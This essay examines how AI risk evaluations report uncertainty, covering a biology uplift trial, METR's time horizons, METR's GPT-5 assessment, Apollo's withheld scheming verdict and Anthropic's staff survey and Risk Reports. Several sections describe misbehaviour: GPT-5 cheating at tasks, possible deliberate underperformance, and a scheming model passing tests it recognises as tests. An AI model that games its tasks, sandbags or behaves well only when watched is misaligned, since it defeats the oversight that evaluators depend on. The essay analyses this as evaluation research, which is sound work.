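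Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for the public, kept the most important qualification by saying that the intervals were wide, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, and the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect". It put the likely uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times but did not explain that this range came from the pooled model, so a reader would assume it came from the 5% and 7% reported just before it.

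Luca Righetti, one of the paper's authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial suggests the overall risk is lower than most experts had thought from benchmark scores, but that such trials may underestimate what models can do in real use. Experts had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

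After seeing the results, 65 of these forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems about right. The trial refuted their forecast that 27% of participants would succeed with AI, since only 4 of 77 did, but it does not rule out their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25.

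Some coverage of the trial was misleading. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* left out that 55% succeeded using the internet without AI, so most of the success it seems to credit to AI was possible without it. The article *Bio hazards* warned that some novices had been "able to synthesise a virus". Some participants did produce a harmless virus from parts the laboratory supplied, but the tasks were separate exercises, and nobody took a virus through the entire process. The paper cautions against concluding that any of them could have done so.

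In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analysed transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, which helps to explain why AI did not help more, and that 2026 models give better advice. But the title implies that AI gave no uplift, which the trial did not establish.

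A trial with a significant result can be misreported too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested how well novices answered biology questions at a computer, with or without AI. It says that those with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The 4.16 figure is a ratio of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of success rates. The benefit was large either way, but the trial measured it in answering questions.

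### What a better trial would need

More participants would help, but a trial with tasks this hard would need many. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, by the usual approximate formula. If 20% succeeded without AI, about 85 in each group would be enough. A higher base rate also narrows the interval. More than half of each group succeeded at cell culture, and the interval for the same participants was 0.97 to 1.62, far narrower than the one for the core tasks.

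Researchers can raise the base rate by allowing more time or choosing easier tasks, but easier tasks resemble the real threat less. They could also make partial progress the main outcome, as long as they choose which steps count before seeing who completed them.

A trial meant to support a safety claim also needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect that researchers would treat as unimportant. They can conclude that AI made no important difference only if the whole interval estimate of the effect lies within that margin. For a claim about danger, only the upper end of the interval matters. Hong and colleagues designed their trial as a superiority trial, to test whether AI helps, so failing to find a benefit could not show that there was none.

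The choice of margin would have decided the conclusion. The researchers' interval ended at 2.62, so they could have declared the uplift acceptable with a margin of 2.8 times, which Anthropic used for its own trial of written plans, but not with a margin of two. Similarly, the result would have passed with a margin of ten percentage points and failed with a margin of five. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before they see any data, or they can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. They also have to justify it by saying how much extra ability would be dangerous, a question OpenAI raised in 2024 but could not answer.

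Trials also have to use current models. Participants in the 2025 trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Both the models and people's skill with them have improved since. Newer models give better advice, but only another trial can measure how many more novices would succeed with it.

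Time is a bigger obstacle to these trials than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. But four people worked on it for over a year, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. With this schedule, developers would sometimes learn about a danger months after release. They could then tighten the safeguards on a model they host, but they could not take back weights they had already published.

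## Independent evaluators: METR's time horizons and Apollo's withheld verdict

METR usually tests models alone, which is quicker than running a trial with human participants, and uses people only to set the scale. It reports the result as a "time horizon" with a confidence interval, so anyone who quotes the figure can also quote the uncertainty. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it went further and gave no formal verdict.

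### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes about half the time. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes.

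METR first pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

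The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and that value of t is the time horizon.

Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 0.7. At the task length where it succeeds 80% of the time, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. That length is 1.39/0.7 ≈ 2 halvings below two hours, or about 30 minutes.

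METR calculates the 95% interval by bootstrapping. It draws new sets of tasks at random from the original suite, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the curve to each set. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. It mainly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

Repeated attempts at one task don't help much with this, because they usually end the same way. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Evaluators therefore learn much more from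 trying a new task than from a sixth attempt at an old one.

### Why the intervals are so wide

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the first estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval extending up to 98 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. By then the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

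These two models' intervals overlap between about 5 and 20 hours. The overlap overstates the uncertainty about which model is better, because both attempted the same tasks and an unrepresentative set of tasks would shift both estimates in the same direction.

The intervals grow because the best models fail few of METR's tasks. To find where success drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that point, and its suite has few very long ones. Suppose the suite had ten tasks of about 12 hours, and a model completed five. The model's true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With the slope used above, those ten tasks alone would put the model's horizon between about 3 and 51 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives this explanation for the Opus 4.6 interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and adds that the human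 times for long tasks are more often guesses.

In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

The published intervals leave out some sources of error. METR's method treats the human times as exact, though most come from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts as well raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) estimated that its own correction for noise in the human times might instead lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not exclude anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

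The trend is much more certain than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler's estimate of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they question what equal steps on the chart mean. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The latest models are far beyond that range, but there may be another range among longer tasks where difficulty barely rises.

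### The November 2026 update

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy for a saturated suite, and on 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published results from a suite that includes them. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no uncertainty interval for the one-week estimate.

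METR needs tasks that models fail, and models start to fail again when the tasks are longer, but timing people on long tasks is very expensive. If four people each attempted the same week-long task, METR would have to pay for a month of work. Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates. The longer tasks remove some of the uncertainty about the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but they add uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people, which is harder to express as an interval.

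METR also added tasks that require judgement and can't be scored by computer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There are too few such tasks to reliably predict how quickly models will improve at them.

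That gap between checkable tasks and other work may matter more than the width of any interval. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real work its employees assign than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. Ramez Naam, an author and investor quoted by Faisal, used published company data to estimate the length of real-work tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. If Naam is even roughly right, treating the time horizon as a measure of office work is an error that resampling would not reveal.

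METR has warned against that reading for some time. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it likens the human times to those of a new employee who doesn't yet know the project.

### How other people quote the figure

In January 2026, a METR researcher published a note on the measure's limits, worried that people were starting to "draw conclusions I don't think the evidence fully supports". In it, METR (2026) gave the Opus 4.5 estimate with its interval and added, "we mean those error bars".

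Many people who cite the figure leave out the error bars. The newsletter Natural 20 told its readers that Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks of over five hours, but METR's figure describes a 50% success rate. For Opus 4.6, it gave only the top of the interval, 98 hours. Coast FM reported in a news story, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), that AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR claimed that the length of tasks doubles, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows how different the two can be. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which later describes the method correctly, says the figure is based on "the longest task that the model can complete".

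The newsletter Understanding AI reported the range of 5 to 66 hours and pointed out that visitors to METR's site see it only if they hover over the dot. It also quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Forecasters have a stronger reason to keep the range, since they feed the number into further calculations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a different METR estimate, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Their opening paragraph includes METR's remark that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. They then convert the estimate into a single speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, and conclude that the world is five months ahead of a scenario they had published earlier. They fairly begin that conclusion with "If they're right", but the headline comparison doesn't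 show how far ahead or behind the world would be at 1.3 times.

### GPT-5: a conclusion that depends on assurances

METR turned a time horizon into a safety claim in August 2025, when it assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe and concluded that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

The argument holds only if the abilities required for a catastrophe are well beyond what METR measured and the measurement is not far too low. METR's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes supports the first condition. The second is harder to establish, since a developer might know of a tool or prompting method that METR hadn't tried, or the model might have held back on purpose.

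METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two ways METR dealt with these possibilities. It used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of the model cheating at its tasks. METR then gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the review of the reasoning was misleading.

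In METR's report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, such assurances included OpenAI's confirmation that METR had not missed any tools or elicitation techniques. METR stated that many of its checks relied on these assurances. It also projected the trend in time horizons and compared the predicted abilities with the threats, so that its conclusion would still hold after the next modest upgrade.

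Safety engineers would recognise most of this. METR makes an inability argument and states its main defeaters, and the reader can see which ones METR tested and which it took on trust. But METR cannot inspect OpenAI's training process, so a mistaken answer from OpenAI could undermine both the scores and the review of the reasoning. The checklist therefore adds less to the other evidence than an independent check would.

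METR also warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. TLDR AI's newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5, Cursor CLI, Grok ads* (2025) summarized the assessment in three sentences. It reported that METR had "determined" that GPT-5 lacked the abilities to pose catastrophic risk "by a large margin", but left out OpenAI's assurances.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems knew how many judgements lay behind an accuracy figure, and had doubts about it. Officials who relied on the missiles but had not produced the figures were more confident in them. Critics who distrusted the whole programme or preferred bombers doubted the figures most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because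 a graph of doubt against distance from the work dips at the officials.

METR's staff fit the first part well, since Rein, Cotra and the January note all urge readers not to rely on the exact number. Natural 20 and Coast FM fit the trough. Naam, who argues that forecasts built on the chart greatly overstate what models do in real work, could represent the distant doubters.

Other people don't fit this pattern well. Understanding AI uses the chart but reported its noise accurately. Nguyen and Fithian are outsiders, but their doubts come from refitting the data themselves, which arguably brings them close to the people who produced it. Cotra's case shows that people who know a measurement's weaknesses can still be confident about the direction it points. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, yet the estimate persuaded her within weeks that her forecasts for 2026 were much too cautious.

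These examples can't show how common the trough is, because misquotations attract more notice than careful quotations. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would require taking a random sample of everything published about one estimate, such as the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and counting how often the interval appears at each distance from METR.

MacKenzie's idea may also apply to METR itself. METR produces time horizons, but in the GPT-5 assessment it was a user of OpenAI's statements about how the model worked. OpenAI's engineers may have had doubts about those statements that were never recorded in the checklist. METR at least listed the statements, so its readers know which claims might be open to doubt.

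### Apollo's withheld verdict

Apollo's tests for scheming put models in staged situations where bad behaviour would give them an advantage. The method works only if the model treats the situation as real. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had given no formal verdict on the model, because the model so often identified its situation as a test.

An invented example shows why Apollo might consider good behaviour in such tests nearly worthless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer. An honest model passes a test 99% of the time, and a schemer that believes the situation is real passes 40% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is a schemer falls to

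(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 4%

Now suppose that the schemer usually spots the test and passes 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 9.6%, so the evaluators have learned almost nothing. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the schemer would spot those too.

It is hard to measure how often this happens. On Anthropic's measure, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, an apparent improvement, but further analysis suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. Counting the times a model mentions being tested therefore gives only a minimum for how often it suspects a test.

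A model that recognises it is being tested can pass an honesty test just by acting honestly while the test lasts. The problem is milder for METR's time horizons, because the model still has to solve the programming tasks to score well. Recognising the test therefore spoils the result only if the model has some reason to fail.

### What it costs to say nothing

An evaluator that withholds a conclusion has little to show for its staff's work and may worry about being invited back. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and computing credit, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses. An evaluator in that position doesn't lose a fee by withholding a verdict, but it still depends on the company's goodwill to test the next model or, as with METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, to see internal evidence.

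The public also loses when an evaluator withholds a verdict. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without one from Apollo. A hurried reader may also mistake "no formal verdict" for the much more reassuring claim that the testers found no problem.

METR sometimes withholds results as well. It publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it "can stand behind", and its site lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one. METR explains that it has limited capacity and that an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. Apollo gave a reason for withholding its verdict, but an outsider can't tell from a gap in METR's chart whether METR was too busy, was still working or didn't trust its estimate.

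Still, Apollo was probably right not to give a verdict. A weak statement such as "no evidence of scheming" would have been accurate, but others would soon have quoted it as reassurance without the caveat about the model recognising the tests, much as TLDR AI dropped OpenAI's assurances.

If new models keep recognising tests, an evaluator that always withholds its verdict will be as unhelpful as the doctors in Davis's polio study, who kept telling parents that it was too early to say. A withheld verdict would be more useful if the evaluator also stated which experiment would settle the question, how long it would take, and what access the developer would have to provide. The developer would then have to decide publicly whether to wait for the experiment.

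## Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo could withhold its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to decide whether the model had crossed any of several capability thresholds. One was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A company with such a model could run as many copies of it as its computers allowed, and AI might then improve faster than anyone could assess the risks.

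Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Outsiders can follow most of what happened between those first answers and the report, because Anthropic published the original count in the system card and later showed METR the survey questions.

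### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy. Anthropic had designed them to rule the ability out, so only a failure was informative, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one task it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. On a set of tasks based on the company's own research projects, it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. It failed a few tasks, such as writing a full compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic judged that the tests had mostly stopped being useful and planned to drop them.

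Asking staff was a sensible replacement in some ways. Junior researchers get vague, week-long assignments that are hard to turn into a scored test, and people who work with a model every day see how it handles them. Respondents reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing such tasks, lost track of large codebases and lacked "taste". Anthropic's usage records also showed that the model had failed at a significant number of real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

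Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4) within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). Answering yes meant judging this more than 50% likely.

Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users. For the Claude Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It conceded that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

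Anthropic wrote that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers, across most or all areas of its research, but it did not decide in advance how many would change its conclusion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether more than one would have been needed.

### From five to none

Eleven of the 16 staff surveyed said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

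Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with the view that the model could replace a researcher, such as that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views and reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

The result then appeared in several places, with less of the history each time.

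| Place | What Anthropic told the reader |
|---|---|
| System card, section on the survey | 11 "unlikely", 3 likely, 2 already possible; all five changed or clarified their views |
| System card, summary of results | 0 of 16 believed it; ruling the ability out is "more tenuous than for any previous model" |
| Risk Report, table of evidence | None of the participants believed that the model "meets the threshold as defined" |
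| Risk Report, executive summary | The model is "far from being able to fully automate" the research; the risk is "very low" |

In the Risk Report, Anthropic did not mention the five or the follow-ups. It did refer readers to the section of the system card that describes them, and acknowledged that the ability was harder to rule out than for past models. But someone who read only the table of evidence would have thought that all 16 people surveyed said no.

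The wording of the conclusion also changed. In the system card, Anthropic described a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear", while in the Risk Report it used the phrase "far from". The contrast is partly misleading because the two phrases refer to different thresholds. The system card is about replacing one junior researcher, and the Risk Report is about automating everything needed to advance AI and other important fields. A model could be close to replacing a junior researcher and still be far from that broader automation.

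By that logic the survey was a cautious test, because if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even a junior researcher, it certainly couldn't replace all the researchers. This reasoning helps Anthropic only if the survey showed that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job.

### The missing answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the published sentence was wrong about one of the five respondents. Anthropic had told METR in correspondence that this person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and "was clearly answering something different".

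That may well be true, but if someone answers a different question, their view on the original one is unknown, and Anthropic had counted that unknown as a no. METR proposed the more accurate wording that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

One answer out of 16 mattered more here than it would in most surveys, because it was the difference between "none" and "none that we know of". The respondent had originally given an answer that implied more risk.

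Anthropic volunteered this information to METR, along with the list of questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Readers could not have learned it from the two published documents.

### What "unlikely" could mean

METR's more serious objection, which applies to all 16 answers, is that the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%.

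If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 30%, each would have ticked "Unlikely", nobody would have needed a follow-up, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic would have published the same result if all 16 had put the chance at 1%. The survey therefore could not distinguish a remote possibility from a serious one, which Anthropic needed to do before calling the risk very low.

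(A 30% chance of replacing junior researchers is not a 30% chance of catastrophe. Full automation is harder, and catastrophe would not automatically follow from it. The survey simply can't get anyone from "below 50%" to "very low".)

A cut-off at 50% also exaggerates the effect of the follow-ups. If each of the five had first put the probability at 60% and then lowered it to 40% after talking it over, the number of yes answers would fall from five to zero, but the average estimate across all 16 people would fall by only 6.25 percentage points (5 × 20 / 16).

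Treating the 16 people as trials, as one would 16 failed attempts at a hacking task, doesn't help either. The 95% upper bound for 0 out of 16 is about 17%, so if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of comparable staff might answer yes. This bound only limits how many people hold an opinion, and they could all be mistaken for the same reason. With the original five yes answers, the same kind of interval runs from about 11% to 59% of staff.

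Mowshowitz objected to the 50% line soon after the system card came out, arguing that Anthropic needed to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold and had only asked whether it was likely. The objection is sound, but he went too far in writing that anyone who thinks the chance is 10% should conclude that the model has crossed the threshold now. A 10% chance means that nobody has ruled the ability out, so a developer might reasonably, as a precaution, classify the model as over the threshold, but the model probably still lacks the ability.

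### Checking only the worrying answers

Anthropic had good reason to ask people about contradictory answers, but less reason to contact everyone who had implied high risk and nobody else. Some of the 11 who ticked "Unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a senior researcher or forgetting the three months of improvements. Anthropic didn't ask them about their answers, so the follow-ups could remove mistaken yes answers but not mistaken no answers.

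METR was also concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. Mowshowitz had asked more bluntly whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes. METR, which had more information than he did, found no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on employees. It called this a minor issue, but noted that it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

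The form was also slightly biased in the same direction. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", so respondents knew which safety level was at stake. Its opening line neutrally described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. But the crucial question was in a table about abilities a junior researcher would have "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could plausibly anchor respondents towards understating the model's abilities, and again graded the problem as minor.

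METR was more worried about whether Anthropic's staff could judge Opus 4.6 reliably at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people are accurate about AI's effect on their own work. In its best-known trial, from 2025, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so Anthropic's staff could have been overrating Opus 4.6 as easily as underrating it.

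Forecasting what better scaffolding might achieve is even harder. Opus 4.6 reached the 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, compared with a 190-fold speed-up with the standard one. A respondent who had never seen the experimental version would have had little basis for predicting what three months of scaffolding work could do. Including people who had spent little time with the model made this problem worse.

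METR recommended several changes to future surveys:

- Add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people write in any percentage.
- Use neutral wording and ask more people.
- Describe what access each participant had to the model, and for how long.

The first change would have taken no extra effort. If all 16 respondents had ticked a box marked "below 1%", the survey would have come much closer to supporting Anthropic's conclusion, although all of them could still have been wrong.

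### How METR grades a claim

METR assessed each main claim in this part of the Risk Report in three ways. *Adequacy of information* covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, without leaving gaps it could easily have filled. *Analytical rigour* covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about how strong the evidence is. *Agreement* is METR's own view of the claim, using any evidence it has, including from elsewhere.

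The information and the reasoning can each be "sufficient", have "significant issues" or have "critical issues". These are the grades in the updated version of the review:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
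| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This would hold even if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its Risk Reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

A reviewer who judges a claim's truth and its support separately can say that it is true but badly supported, which they could not express with a single mark out of ten. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was not convinced that the second conclusion followed from the first.

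METR's main reason was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI might still improve at a dangerous pace. Anthropic seems to accept this, because elsewhere in the same Risk Report it defines the dangerous capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It concludes that its models can't do either, but its evidence was mostly about full automation.

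Anthropic had only a little evidence about acceleration. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, though it had "low confidence" in this. It later argued, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that doubling each person's productivity does far less than double the rate of progress. That is probably right, but the February report did not include this argument.

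METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic had called AI research its "early proxy" for those fields. METR thought this was probably correct but found no explicit argument for it in the report.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show that the risk was very low. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that it was. Anthropic's private material, which included examples of the model's mistakes, made the risk look lower, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company.

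That evidence came mainly from METR's evaluations and the model's months of public use. Nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 substantially automating any dangerous branch of science. METR's time horizon estimate could not have settled the matter by itself, because its interval for this model reached 66 hours, longer than a working week. The months of public use are more persuasive. A laboratory that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, but with so many users, it's hard to believe nobody would have noticed.

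Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion, and experience after release could not have informed the decision to release the model. The "very low" claim turned out to be right, but it was overconfident given the evidence Anthropic gave its readers in February.

METR's grades understate this. METR defines an issue as critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. Since the outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was true, hardly any flaw in the argument could have counted as critical. METR acknowledged that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and classed some issues as critical if Anthropic couldn't supply it. A reader who only glanced at the table would see several ticks for "agree" and nothing marked critical, and might conclude that the report had passed.

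In Anthropic's defence, the survey made little difference to the precautions it took. If Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 was over the threshold, its policy would have required a level of security that was already in place and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. Anthropic wrote that case anyway, citing the uncertainty, and published it on 10 February. It had therefore taken the main precaution before it called the risk very low. The survey could mislead only people outside the company who read the Risk Report to find out how worried to be.

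### The correction and the veto

METR began reviewing the Risk Report on 6 March and sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March. On 27 April it delivered two versions of its review, an original based on the report as it stood and an update based on the assumption that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey form had. Leaving that word out made the result sound slightly stronger, because respondents had said modest improvements would not be enough and might have answered differently about ambitious ones. The updated review grades the report's information as sufficient only because METR assumed Anthropic would correct the report's account of the missing answer.

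METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended that people read the original. This was a good decision, because people who read only a corrected report and a favourable review of it may not learn what was wrong with the original.

Anthropic could have blocked publication of either version. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let the company redact sensitive information, and Anthropic also had a general right of veto because the two organizations were still piloting the process. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed METR to publish a critical review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

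A company's veto over publication does the most damage to trust in favourable reviews, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones the company suppressed. Anthropic provided some protection here by allowing METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would at least have noticed that the review was never published.

### The next survey

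In April, Anthropic published the results of a similar survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. This time Anthropic published the numbers without contacting participants to clarify their answers, but said it suspected the numbers would "go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before.

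This was more transparent than reporting zero, although readers still had to take the expected drop on trust. The raw numbers are also a reason to doubt the method. Five of 16 people had given the more worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about a model whose gains Anthropic described as above its previous trend. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a rise in the true share. The similar results may also mean that the question measures how people interpret "drop-in replacement" more than it measures the model.

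By the time it assessed Mythos Preview, Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey. It had also changed the threshold, which now required a model to replace all of its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress (it returned to the question of research speed in its August Risk Report). Anthropic's main stated reason for thinking that Mythos Preview fell short was its own daily experience with the model, as judged by the executive responsible for its scaling policy. It conceded that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to convey to others, and printed several of the model's failures as examples. In one, the model made four factual errors in a single tutorial, and the user was still finding mistakes after asking twice for a fact-check.

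## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: two judgements near a limit

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Two of its conclusions were close calls, and Anthropic handled its doubts about them in opposite ways. It rated the risk from misaligned models one step higher than its own argument supported, because it had become less sure of that argument. But it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, even though it called a doubling plausible in the private version of the report.

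### Where "very low" came from

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first full assessment of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as practice for the reports it expected to need later. That assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. They therefore did not state an upper limit for "very low" risk.

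The rating relied on three general claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. The team was only "moderately confident" about the model's goals and abilities. The risk could still be very low, because a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together.

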